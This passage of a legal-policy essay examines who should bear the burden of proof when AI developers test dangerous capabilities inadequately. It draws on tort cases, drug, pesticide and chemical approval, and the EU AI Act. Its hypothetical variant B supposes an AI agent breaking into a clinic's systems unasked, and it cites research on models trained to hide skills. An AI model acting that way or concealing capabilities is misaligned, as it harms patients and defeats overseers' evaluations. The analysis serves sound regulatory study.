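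The Bundesgerichtshof (1995) then considered how strong the check must be. A nine-year-old girl was fetching mineral water from her parents' cellar when a bottle exploded and badly damaged her left eye. The bottling company visually inspected its bottles several times, shone light through the base and mouth of each one, and put them under a pressure of 5 bar, a third more than a filled bottle has to withstand. The lower courts accepted that this was the state of the art and dismissed her claim.

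The Bundesgerichtshof reversed the decision because the lower court should have asked an expert whether testing at 5 bar was enough. Ordinary spring-water bottles were tested at 5.5 to 6 bar, and even that missed some dangerous ones. The company could answer that its bottles were thicker. It also did not have to use enough pressure to burst every cracked bottle, because a test that significantly reduced the risk would suffice. But it could not rely on having the best available machine, because the machine detected damage only at the base and neck. People had to look for the rest as 15,000 bottles an hour went past, and at about four bottles a second they were unlikely to notice a chip a few millimetres wide.

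Arguing over whether 5 bar was enough pressure to test a bottle is much like arguing over whether five attempts are enough to test a model. The company's bottle had passed its test, but the court asked whether that test could have found the danger. By the same reasoning, a developer that relied on an automated benchmark would have to explain why it did not also let skilled people try to get the model to break into systems.

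The consequence of an inadequate check is much less useful to the clinic's patient. As the Bundesgerichtshof's headnote makes clear, the producer must then prove that the bottle was not damaged while the producer was responsible for it. With an AI model, there is seldom doubt about whether a defect arose before the product left the producer, because storage does not damage a model as it can a bottle. The shift could matter if an app maker trained the model further and each company blamed the other for the result. But the German rule does not presume that a stronger test would have prevented the injury, which is the hardest thing for a patient in variant A to prove.

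### The motel without a lifeguard

California's Supreme Court shifted the burden of proof on causation to a motel in a case about two drownings. In June 1961, Morris Haft and his five-year-old son Mark were alone in the motel's pool in Palm Springs. Another guest saw them playing on rubber rafts and, more than half an hour later, found their bodies at the deep end. The motel had neither provided a lifeguard nor put up a sign saying there was none, though state law required it to do one or the other.

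The jury found for the motel, and the family appealed. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, Tobriner (1970) wrote for a unanimous court that the motel was negligent as a matter of law. The remaining question was whether a lifeguard would have saved the two victims. A lifeguard's main job is to rescue swimmers, but an attentive one also sees how an accident happens. By not hiring one, the motel had deprived the family of its best witness. The court therefore ordered a new trial at which the motel would have to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths.

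The motel also argued that it could have obeyed the law by putting up a cheap sign, which would have told the Hafts only what they could already see. The court refused to judge the motel's failure by the easier option because the motel had taken neither. An AI developer might similarly argue that the law let it choose among several kinds of test, and that the weakest acceptable one would have revealed no problem. Under the reasoning in *Haft*, a developer that ran no acceptable test could not rely on that argument.

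Tobriner stated two conditions for shifting the burden. There must be a substantial probability that the defendant's negligence was a cause of the accident, and the same negligence must make it practically impossible for the claimant to prove causation conclusively. In *Haft*, the pool was small and a lifeguard would have had only two people to watch, so a rescue would have been very likely.

Advocate Magazine's *The case of the missing evidence* calls the case a narrow exception, and later decisions support this. In *Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400* (Chin, 2001, majority opinion), several men attacked a delivery worker at a large apartment complex with broken gates and no daytime guards. An expert was ready to testify that better security would have prevented the attack. The California Supreme Court ruled for the owners by four votes to three because nobody knew who the attackers were or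 how they had got in, and they might have been tenants entitled to be there.

Variant A is closer to *Saelzler* than to *Haft* because a criminal chose to attack the clinic and might have succeeded despite better precautions. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 90% chance that a stronger test would have revealed the model's skill, an 80% chance that the developer would then have improved its safeguards, and a 50% chance that those safeguards would have stopped the criminal. The chance of all three is 36%. Even if the court shifted the burden, an American developer could win on those figures, since it is 64% likely that a stronger test would not have prevented the attack. The shift helps an American patient mainly when the evidence is too thin to support any estimate. It would help much more under a 90% standard of proof, because 64% would not be enough to clear the developer.

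A capability test also differs from a lifeguard in that a test carried out months before the attack might have prevented it but could not have recorded how it happened. A developer's closest equivalent to a lifeguard is the system that monitors and logs what its agents do. If the developer in variant B ran its agent without such a system, and nobody can reconstruct how the clinic's systems failed, the patient has a good argument for applying *Haft*.

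### The loader at Santa Cruz

In August 1970 Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader weighing nearly eight tonnes at a building site in Santa Cruz, California. He was lifting timber on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped off, and a falling piece of timber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers (extendable legs for stability), a roll bar and seat belts. The manufacturer blamed his inexperience, and the jury found in its favour by ten votes to two.

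In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (Tobriner, 1978), the court overturned the verdict because the trial judge had defined a defect too narrowly. The court set out two ways to prove that a design is defective. A claimant can show that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury can consider how serious and likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what the cost and disadvantages of that design would have been.

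The burden of persuasion shifts to the manufacturer, so the manufacturer loses if the jury cannot decide. Tobriner explained that most of the evidence on these points is technical and held by the manufacturer. He also stressed that the jury must judge the product, not the manufacturer's conduct, and may use hindsight, so a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

In an elicitation dispute, this rule has the unusual advantage that the patient doesn't have to prove the developer had a duty to run a stronger test. In variant B, once the patient shows that the agent's design caused the injury, for example by letting it run any command without asking anyone, the developer must prove how small the risk was. A developer that hardly tested the agent's behaviour will have very little evidence of that. Because the jury uses hindsight, the patient can also rely on tests that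 nobody had thought of at release.

The claimant's first step can be easy. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a passenger fell from her seat when a city bus turned sharply. The California Supreme Court let her case go to a jury on her own testimony and photographs showing no handrail within reach. In variant A, however, the patient would have to show that a particular feature of the model's safeguards let the criminal through, and would normally need the account logs to do so.

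California has since narrowed the rest of *Barker*. In 1988 its Supreme Court excluded prescription drugs from this kind of design liability, partly to avoid discouraging companies from developing them. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) it limited the consumer-expectations test to products whose users know from everyday experience how safe they should be. That would push many AI cases towards the risk-benefit test, where the manufacturer has the burden of proof. Alaska adopted *Barker*'s burden-shifting rule, but most states leave the burden on the claimant, who often has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

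### Evidential damage

The lifeguard and bottle cases solve similar problems with separate rules. *Liability for Uncertainty* (Porat and Stein, 1997) proposes the general principle that carelessly leaving someone without the evidence they need is a harm in its own right, called evidential damage. Porat and Stein consider the law of spoliation too narrow because it focuses on physical destruction and usually requires intent. In their view, evidence consists of the conclusions people can draw from things, so someone can cause evidential damage without destroying anything.

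Porat and Stein suggest two remedies for missing evidence. If whoever is responsible for the gap is a party to the case, the court can rule against them when neither side has met the standard of proof. Porat and Stein cite a 1994 decision in which Alaska's Supreme Court shifted the burden in a malpractice case because a hospital had negligently failed to keep records. If whoever is responsible is not a party, they can pay for the fall in the claim's settlement value. For example, if a patient with a €200,000 claim would have had a 60% chance of winning with the missing records but has a 20% chance without them, the claim has lost €80,000 on a simple calculation. This remedy could apply to an outside testing company that threw away its transcripts, even though it had nothing to do with the injury.

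Stein (2014), in *Evidential Damage*, renewed the proposal after a Florida medical case, *Saunders v. Dickens*. A neurologist who had not ordered a scan of a patient's neck relied in his defence on testimony from the surgeon who later treated the patient. The surgeon said that an earlier scan would not have changed how he treated the patient. Florida's Supreme Court held that such testimony was inadmissible and could not shield the neurologist from his own negligence. By similar reasoning, a developer should not escape liability by testifying that it would have released the model whatever a better test had shown. The court should instead ask what a careful developer would have done.

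Friedman (1997), in *Dealing with Evidentiary Deficiency*, replies that a special claim for evidential damage should have only a limited role, and looks first to remedies within the original lawsuit. Courts have mostly taken that view. In 1998 California's Supreme Court refused to let a child sue a hospital separately for allegedly destroying records of his birth, noting that courts could already punish a party for destroying evidence, including through jury instructions. Friedman also notes that closing some gaps in information would place too great a burden on society. He asks whether the person responsible could reasonably have avoided or reduced the gap, which is a sensible question to ask about a missing test.

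### Makers of toxic products who did not test

Two American law professors applied similar ideas to untested products in 1997. Both addressed general causation, which is whether a substance can cause a given illness at all. A claimant usually needs scientific studies to prove this, and there may be none if the manufacturer never commissioned any.

Margaret Berger, in *Eliminating General Causation*, proposed dropping the requirement to prove causation and holding a company liable for negligently failing to develop and share important information about its product's risks. Wendy Wagner, in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, proposed a rebuttable presumption. If the manufacturer had not done basic safety testing and the product could plausibly have caused the claimant's illness, the manufacturer would have to prove that the product did not cause it. Both wanted to stop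 the law from rewarding companies for knowing less. American courts have generally kept the ordinary requirement to prove causation.

The main objection is that a company may have to pay for an injury it did not cause, as the history of silicone breast implants shows. Manufacturers sold them for decades with little research into their long-term effects, and by 1995 lawsuits had driven Dow Corning, a leading manufacturer, into bankruptcy. In 1999 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found no good evidence that the implants caused diseases throughout the body, although they often ruptured or caused problems in nearby tissue. Under Berger's proposal, poor testing could have made a manufacturer liable for diseases its implants did not cause. Wendy Wagner's version is easier to defend, because the manufacturer could use the later research to clear itself.

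The argument for shifting the burden is also weaker for an AI model's capabilities than for a chemical's effects. It may take decades of studies to find out whether a substance causes cancer, but it may take only a few weeks to find out whether a model can break into a computer. If somebody still has the model, the patient can ask for that test even after the injury. The developer's failure to test therefore leaves a permanent gap in the evidence only if the relevant version no longer exists or nobody can recreate the conditions in which it ran.

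### Which missing tests should count

A claimant can always think of one more test, so if any omitted test could shift the burden, every developer would always bear it. Ten sets of tools, 20 styles of prompt, five token budgets and four ways of training the model further make 4,000 combinations. Trying each combination 50 times on 100 tasks would take 20 million runs. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, that would cost $200 million, and it would test only intrusion skills.

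A missing test should therefore count only if the developer had a duty to run it, or an equally demanding one, before the injury. In *Haft* the duty came from a statute that named the precaution. The testing duty in Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act is less specific, because it requires state-of-the-art methods without listing them. A German court might nevertheless treat it as a law that protects individuals. In the fowl-pest case the manufacturer had broken such a law by supplying dangerous medicine, and the Bundesgerichtshof said this breach alone raised a presumption of fault. Whether Article 55 protects individuals in that sense is as uncertain as whether it is a product safety requirement under the directive.

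Without a statute, the duty to test must come from ordinary care. The 1995 bottle case offers the workable limit that a test must reduce the risk significantly but need not catch every dangerous product. In the clinic example, a developer releasing its model in January 2027 could hardly defend testing the model's intrusion skills without tools, because it was well known by then that attackers would use them. It could justify stopping at fifty attempts when its results had levelled off. A developer's published policy can also be evidence. A developer that promised to test with tools and did not will struggle to argue that such a test was excessive.

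The claimant should also have to show that the missing test would probably have found the danger, as German medical law requires of patients. The burden should shift only on facts that the test would have helped to establish. A developer that tested badly might reasonably have to prove that better testing would not have led it to improve its safeguards. It is harder to justify shifting the burden on whether the criminal used its model, because no test before release could have answered that, though the shift would be easier to justify if the developer had kept no account logs.

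### Keeping models, transcripts and safeguards

The most important thing for a developer to keep is the model itself, since a new test can often replace a missing one. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. Its stated reasons concerned safety research, its users and the models' possible interests. It did not mention lawsuits, but the promise would still help a patient who wanted a neutral expert to test an old version.

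To reproduce what happened at the clinic, the expert would need not only the weights but also the instructions the developer gave the model, the filters that screened requests, the software that connected the model to its tools, and settings such as the amount of randomness. A developer may change any of these several times a month without changing the weights. If it keeps no dated copies, an expert can find out what the model could do but not whether that day's safeguards would have stopped the criminal.

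Storing old models and test records is inexpensive. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which would cost roughly $500 a year at typical cloud prices of about $20 per terabyte per month. A test of 5,000 runs with 50 million tokens each would produce at most about one terabyte of text. The larger costs are keeping old software working and protecting the weights from theft, which gives the developer a reason to keep old models offline. Keeping records of users' conversations also raises privacy concerns. In May 2025 the judge in the New York copyright litigation ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete, and this obligation lasted until that September. Transcripts of a developer's own capability tests seldom contain such personal information.

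The time limits for lawsuits are a guide to how long to keep this material. Under the EU directive, a claimant has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or after 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. Signatories to the European Commission's code of practice commit to keeping documentation of their evaluations for at least ten years after release. That matches the normal limit, but a description of a test is a poor substitute for the transcripts, because an expert can rescore transcripts under different rules.

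A developer that expects a lawsuit must stop any automatic deletion that affects the case. In variant B, the developer must save the agent's logs and the exact version of the model and its safeguards as soon as it hears about the break-in. Otherwise, if the model is hosted, a routine update could within days replace the version that caused the injury, before the patient has found a lawyer.

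## Approval rules that make the applicant prove its testing was adequate

Courts usually examine a developer's missing tests only after an injured person sues. When a law requires approval before sale, every developer has to justify its testing in advance, and the regulator refuses approval if doubts remain. In the clinic example, the regulator could reject the application without the outside team's 45% result, because five attempts without tools reveal too little about what the model can do.

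### Applicants and agencies under section 556(d)

Under section 556(d) of the US Administrative Procedure Act, the provision behind the miner's case, *Greenwich Collieries*, the party seeking an order in a formal hearing before a federal agency bears the burden of persuasion by default. The act treats a licence as a kind of order, so the rule covers a company applying for a licence as well as an agency seeking a fine.

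To reach that reading, the US Supreme Court had to reject its own 1983 remark that section 556(d) concerned only the burden of production. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, reasoned that lawyers ordinarily used "burden of proof" to mean the burden of persuasion when Congress passed the act in 1946. Three justices dissented. The standard of proof in these hearings is a preponderance of the evidence.

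Agencies decide most applications on paper, without a formal hearing, so the grounds for refusal in the licensing statute usually matter more than section 556(d). But the burden of proof still differs between licences and penalties. The Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) rules make a company prove that its drug is safe and effective when the agency holds a hearing on that question, whereas the FDA must prove the violation when it seeks a civil fine.

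An approval requirement also simplifies some penalty cases. To punish a company for selling without approval, an agency has to prove the sale and the lack of approval, but not that the product was dangerous or poorly tested.

### New drugs in the United States

Section 355 of title 21 of the U.S. Code forbids anyone to sell a new drug without an approval in effect. Before 1962, an application took effect automatically, normally after 60 days, unless the FDA stopped it. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept it off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in other countries. In 1962 Congress ended automatic approval, requiring the FDA to approve each application before the drug could be sold, and required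 companies to show that their drugs were effective as well as safe.

A company designs its own trials, often after discussing them with the FDA, and pays hospitals and contractors to run them. The FDA can halt a human trial that looks too dangerous. It can ask for further studies after the company submits its results, and it can order some safety studies even after approval.

The FDA's regulation on refusals, in the online Code of Federal Regulations, follows section 355(d). The agency can refuse a drug if the company's investigations lack "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" to show whether the drug is safe. It can also refuse if the results do not show that the drug is safe, or if there is too little information to decide. Similar wording would suit an elicitation dispute, because a regulator could refuse a model over a missing test method without showing that the model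 was dangerous.

To show that a drug works, the company needs "substantial evidence"; testimonials and strong sales are not enough. The statutory definition, which the court quoted in *Pfizer Inc v. Richardson*, requires adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug is effective.

*USV Pharmaceutical v. Weinberger* (1973) concerned drugs containing citrus bioflavonoid, which the FDA had approved when companies only had to show that their drugs were safe. The agency later asked for proof that they worked. According to the US Supreme Court, the company submitted no adequate and well-controlled investigations, and the FDA withdrew its approvals. The Court rejected the company's argument that a transitional clause exempted its older drugs.

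A regulator can refuse approval because a product's testing was inadequate, without having to prove that the product is unsafe or ineffective. In August 2024, for example, the FDA declined to approve MDMA for use with therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, and asked the applicant, Lykos Therapeutics, for another large trial. Most participants could tell whether they had received MDMA or a placebo, which can exaggerate the apparent benefit. The company had also failed to systematically record effects such as euphoria, which matter for judging the risk of abuse. The FDA could refuse approval because of these flaws even though the treatment may well work.

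### Pesticides in the United States

A company needs a registration from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it can sell a pesticide. Under the Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act, the product must do its job without "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". These effects include risks to people as well as nature. The EPA weighs them against economic and social benefits, so it can register a fairly dangerous pesticide if the product is useful enough.

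The EPA has more control over the test protocol than the FDA does. Its regulations list the studies it requires for each type of pesticide use, and its guidelines describe how to run them. The applicant pays laboratories to do the work. The EPA can require more data at any time, even years after registering a pesticide, and can suspend the registration if the company doesn't provide it.

Applicants who choose and pay their own testers need supervision. In the 1970s, US officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, one of the country's largest contract laboratories, had fabricated data, and that hundreds of its pesticide studies were invalid. The FDA and the EPA responded with rules that require laboratories to keep raw data and allow inspections. An AI regulator that relied on outside testers would need similar access to their test transcripts.

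In *Pollinator Stewardship Council v. EPA* (2015), beekeepers and their allies challenged the EPA's approval of the insecticide sulfoxaflor. Dow AgroSciences had applied to register the product, and the EPA judged the company's studies on bees inconclusive. The agency first proposed a conditional registration while Dow did more research. It then granted a full registration with a lower maximum dose, although Dow had not completed the extra studies. A federal appeals court struck down the registration because the EPA had relied on data it had itself found inadequate.

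The beekeepers' right to sue was essential. If an AI law let only developers appeal, no one could challenge an approval in court for being too lenient.

### Chemicals in the European Union

Article 5 of REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, is headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA). REACH specifies the required studies, which become more demanding at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, and companies must generally follow EU test methods. They commission the tests and share data and costs with others registering the same substance. For some of the more demanding studies, they must submit a proposal to ECHA before starting. ECHA can order a company to supply missing studies, and a national authority evaluating a substance can ask ECHA to demand information beyond the standard list.

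Registration is easier to obtain than the heading suggests, because ECHA initially checks whether the dossier is complete, not whether the studies are adequate, and examines only some dossiers in depth. In 2018 Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment reported that about a third of the dossiers it had examined for the highest-volume chemicals did not meet the requirements. Under an AI law of this type, the developer in the clinic example might reach the market with its 3% result just by submitting a complete dossier.

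REACH is much stricter about a list of the most hazardous substances, which companies may not use after a set date without the European Commission's authorisation. The applicant must show either that it adequately controls the risk, or that the benefits outweigh the risk and no suitable alternative exists. In 2016 the Commission authorised lead chromate pigments for paints and road markings, and Sweden sued because it believed safer pigments were available. In *Sweden v Commission* (T-837/16, 2019), the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation, holding that if the evidence leaves real uncertainty about alternatives, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and the Commission must refuse. The Court of Justice upheld most of that judgment in 2021.

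Showing that no alternative exists means proving a negative, as does showing that a model lacks a capability. The General Court accepted that negligible doubts need not prevent an authorisation. But it is much easier to survey the paints on sale than to test every way of prompting a model.

### Proving that a capability is absent

To win approval, the developer in the clinic example would have to show that better prompts, tools or further training would not reveal a dangerous skill at intrusion. No finite series of tests can fully prove this. If a model fails a task in all *n* independent attempts, its true success rate per attempt could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Five failures are compatible with a per-attempt success rate of up to 45%. Fifty failures reduce that limit to about 6%, and 300 reduce it to about 1%.

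Even if a model fails 300 times without tools, the regulator learns little about how it would do with tools. Without an agreed rule for when to stop testing, the regulator can always ask for one more method, and the developer can stop as soon as it has a low score.

A company that checks its drug trial data repeatedly can stop when the results happen to look good. If the drug does nothing, checking five times and stopping at the first statistically significant result raises the chance of a false success from 5% to about 14%. The FDA therefore expects a company to fix the main endpoint (the outcome that decides the trial), the sample size and the analysis in advance. The company can also ask the FDA to agree to the design in writing. After the trial starts, the agency can go back on that agreement only if it identifies a substantial scientific issue essential to judging safety or effectiveness.

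The FDA's policy on diabetes drugs from 2008 to 2020 is an even closer comparison, because companies had to show the absence of a harm, namely an unacceptable increase in heart attacks and strokes. No trial could prove an increase of exactly zero, so the agency set a margin. Before approval, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the drug's risk had to be below 1.8 times the comparison group's risk. If it was above 1.3 times, the company had to run another trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3.

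A sloppy test usually hurts a company trying to prove that its drug works, but it helps a developer trying to prove that its model lacks a capability. An elicitation test therefore needs a positive control, meaning a check that the testers would have found the capability if it had been there. In 2024, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained models to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. Further training on a few good examples often recovered the skill without the password. A regulator could give the developer's testers a model locked in this way, and disregard their negative results on the developer's own model if they failed to unlock it.

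For variant A, an agreed rule might contain the following, with figures chosen only for illustration:

- **Pass mark:** the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the share of tasks solved is below 10%, on tasks the developer has not seen.
- **Methods:** the testers use every relevant tool, prompting technique and training method published at least three months before the application.
- **Stopping point:** the testers start with fifty attempts per task and keep doubling the number until two doublings in a row each add less than two percentage points.
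- **Positive control:** the same testers recover a hidden skill from a locked model.

The developer's 3% score would meet the pass mark, because the confidence interval for three successes on 100 tasks reaches only about 8.5%, but the developer would fail on its methods. Doubling fifty attempts per task twice would mean 200 attempts per task, or 20,000 runs across the 100 tasks. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, that would cost roughly $200,000 for each set of tools.

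Variant B needs a different test. To show with 95% confidence that the agent breaks in without being asked in fewer than one in 10,000 ordinary tasks, the developer would have to run about 30,000 realistic tasks with no break-ins. The developer would probably find it harder to make the tasks realistic than to pay for them.

The parties should also agree on what happens if someone invents a better testing method after approval. In 2008 the EPA registered the insecticide flubendiamide on condition that its makers would give up the registration if the agency later found unreasonable effects. The EPA made that finding in 2016, Bayer refused to withdraw the product, and the agency cancelled the registration. An AI approval could likewise require new tests when an important new technique appears and set the score at which the approval would end.

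### Proposals for AI models

Congress has not required AI models to pass a safety test before release, but several proposals would move in that direction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the most powerful models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could then block a release.

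Amodei's legislative outline of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that government agencies or testers they license would carry out mandatory tests, and that the government could block training and internal use as well as commercial releases. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process" for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgements.

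Neither essay settles who loses if the tests are inconclusive. In June, Amodei wrote that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which suggests the developer loses. But his detailed proposals in both essays would let the government block a model that presents an unacceptable risk, which suggests the government must first establish the risk. Under that wording, the developer in the clinic example might benefit from a poor test unless the law also let the regulator refuse a model for inadequate testing.

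The threshold for blocking a model could matter just as much. Politico obtained a confidential draft bill from Anthropic in October. The bill would let the government block only models that threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). An attack on one clinic would fall far short of this threshold, although a model that could shut down hundreds of clinics might not.

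The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, resembles an approval law, but a developer that cooperated fully with testing could release its model even if the tests went badly. The bill covers systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. To release one, a developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights on request. Developers that broke these rules would be fined at least $1 million a day.

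The bill is stronger on elicitation. The programme's tests would have to "match or exceed anticipated real-world AI jailbreaking techniques" (methods of getting past a model's safeguards), and its testers would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers. Five attempts without tools would fall far short of this standard. The department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute concerned with extreme AI risks, supports the bill despite some small problems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their AI legislation.

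Other senators were then negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, subject to a challenge in federal court. They had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). One idea was to let the commerce secretary request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). Developers would then have to produce evidence, but unconvincing evidence would not necessarily stop a release.

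Congress would also have to decide whether approval protects a developer from later lawsuits. The Supreme Court held that FDA approval of certain high-risk medical devices blocks many injury claims under state law (*Riegel v. Medtronic*, 2008), but refused to give a drug maker similar protection against a claim over inadequate warnings (*Wyeth v. Levine*, 2009). Amodei argues that compliance with an AI law should not shield companies from liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), agrees but adds that liability is not enough on its own. If Congress took the *Riegel* approach instead, a patient could lose the right to sue because a regulator had accepted a test that later proved inadequate.

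### Delay, capture and missing standards

Amodei notes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory system. A similar wait would make most AI models obsolete before release, and it would delay hospitals' access to models that could find flaws in hospital security. But much of the time in drug development is spent observing patients over months or years, while an AI developer can run thousands of intrusion tests at once and finish in days or weeks.

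The regulator's staff are a more likely bottleneck. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model. Such a rule would repeat the weakness of drug law before 1962, when a drug was approved by default if the FDA did not respond. It would be safer to hold the model back until the regulator decides, and let the developer ask a court to order a prompt decision.

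Some critics want much less regulation. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londono (2026) argues for light-touch rules that address the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. He also notes that the president could veto any bill.

Approval rules can also protect large companies from competition, because those companies can afford to apply and have experts who can help write the tests. A high computing threshold would exempt most start-ups, but also any smaller model that was unusually good at intrusion. Regulators could also reduce costs by sharing tasks, tools and locked models, much as REACH makes companies share chemical data. To limit the industry's influence, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups have asked the Senate to let the government set the standards and to make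 independent evaluations mandatory. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run service could be faster than building a private testing industry, because there are only about five leading developers to assess.

Politicians could abuse a power to block models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns. The order is a good reason to distrust open-ended powers, but the government evidently issued it without an approval law. A statute with specific grounds for refusal, published reasons and a right of appeal could give developers more protection than they have now.

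The lack of settled test standards is the hardest objection to answer. If nobody has defined an adequate test, a regulator that can refuse approval whenever it has doubts can refuse any model. Drug law offers a partial reply, since the FDA did not define "adequate and well-controlled" trials in its regulations until 1970, eight years after Congress introduced the requirement. An AI regulator could start by requiring proof only where reasonable tests exist, as they do for a model's ability to break into computer systems. Requiring the same proof that an agent will never do so unasked would be premature, because developers do not yet know how to build tests that reliably represent ordinary use.

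## Who must prove what when regulators enforce AI testing duties

The EU's AI Act, which covers general-purpose AI models, and the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed for the most advanced models require developers to test, document and report, but not to get approval before release. To punish a developer, a regulator generally has to prove a breach. The EU puts the burden of proof on the developer for one preliminary question, whether its model is powerful enough for the strictest duties to apply.

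### How the EU classifies powerful models

The testing duty in Article 55 of the AI Act covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The Commission seldom has to prove this, because the article presumes such capabilities if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Below that figure, the Commission can still designate a model without the presumption, but it has to justify the decision using criteria such as benchmark results and the number of users.

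A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the developer can submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" with the notification to show that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If it fails to demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments. The developer therefore bears the burden of persuasion, and if the evidence is evenly balanced, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

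A developer contesting its model's classification can submit evidence such as benchmark results and forecasts based on the size of the training run, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), but it must comply with the strict duties while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as grounds for declassifying a model, because they reduce a risk that the model still presents.

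Weak elicitation could support a false rebuttal. Suppose the developer in the clinic example trained its model with 3 × 10^25 operations and tells the Commission that the model solved 3% of intrusion tasks, while the best rival solved 40%. If only the rival had tools and fifty attempts, much of that difference may come from how the models were tested. The developer may still sincerely believe its own score.

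The Commission can reject this argument without showing that the model could do better. It only has to explain that five attempts without tools give a lower bound on the model's performance, so the comparison is weak evidence. The danger is that the developer reports the two percentages without the test settings and the Commission accepts them. If the information later proves incomplete or incorrect, the developer must notify the Commission again, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

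The Commission's power to fine the developer for a misleading notification is less certain. Article 101 penalises misleading information in the same clause as failure to answer a formal request, so the developer could argue that the clause covers only answers to such requests. The Commission can avoid the problem by asking about prompts, tools and attempts in a formal request before it decides.

### From an information request to a fine

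Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can request the documents that a developer must keep under the act and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Unlike a patient seeking disclosure, the Commission does not have to bring a lawsuit or show that a claim is plausible. It can also ask for a written explanation of why the developer's engineers stopped at five attempts, which a patient may not be able to get under the product liability directive.

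EU competition law suggests a limit on what the Commission can demand from AI developers. In *Orkem* (374/87, 1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission can make a company hand over documents and answer factual questions, but cannot make it admit an infringement that the Commission has to prove. By analogy, the Commission could ask a developer which tools it used, but could not make it admit that its testing was inadequate.

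Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the answers are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. This allows the AI Office to run new elicitation tests, which a patient probably cannot make a developer run.

The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), make these evaluations much stronger than a test of the public product. The Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure, and this access can match or exceed that of the developer's own staff. It can specify a minimum speed, which matters for a test with thousands of runs. The developer must also remove technical constraints that would materially impede the evaluation, which should include safeguards that make a capable model look incapable.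 If necessary, the Commission can make the developer switch off logging so that the developer cannot see which tasks the evaluators use.

Article 93 then allows the Commission to request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright. The article does not mention Article 55, so the Commission apparently cannot use this power to order a developer to repeat an inadequate capability test. The Commission can require safeguards only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It can also restrict or recall a model where necessary and appropriate. A developer can avoid such measures by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding and which could include better testing.

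Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €100 million, the cap would therefore be 15% of turnover. The Commission can impose a fine for an intentional or negligent breach of the act, including a bad answer to an information request or a refusal to give access to the model. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a cap of 1% for refusals, but Article 101 has no such exception.

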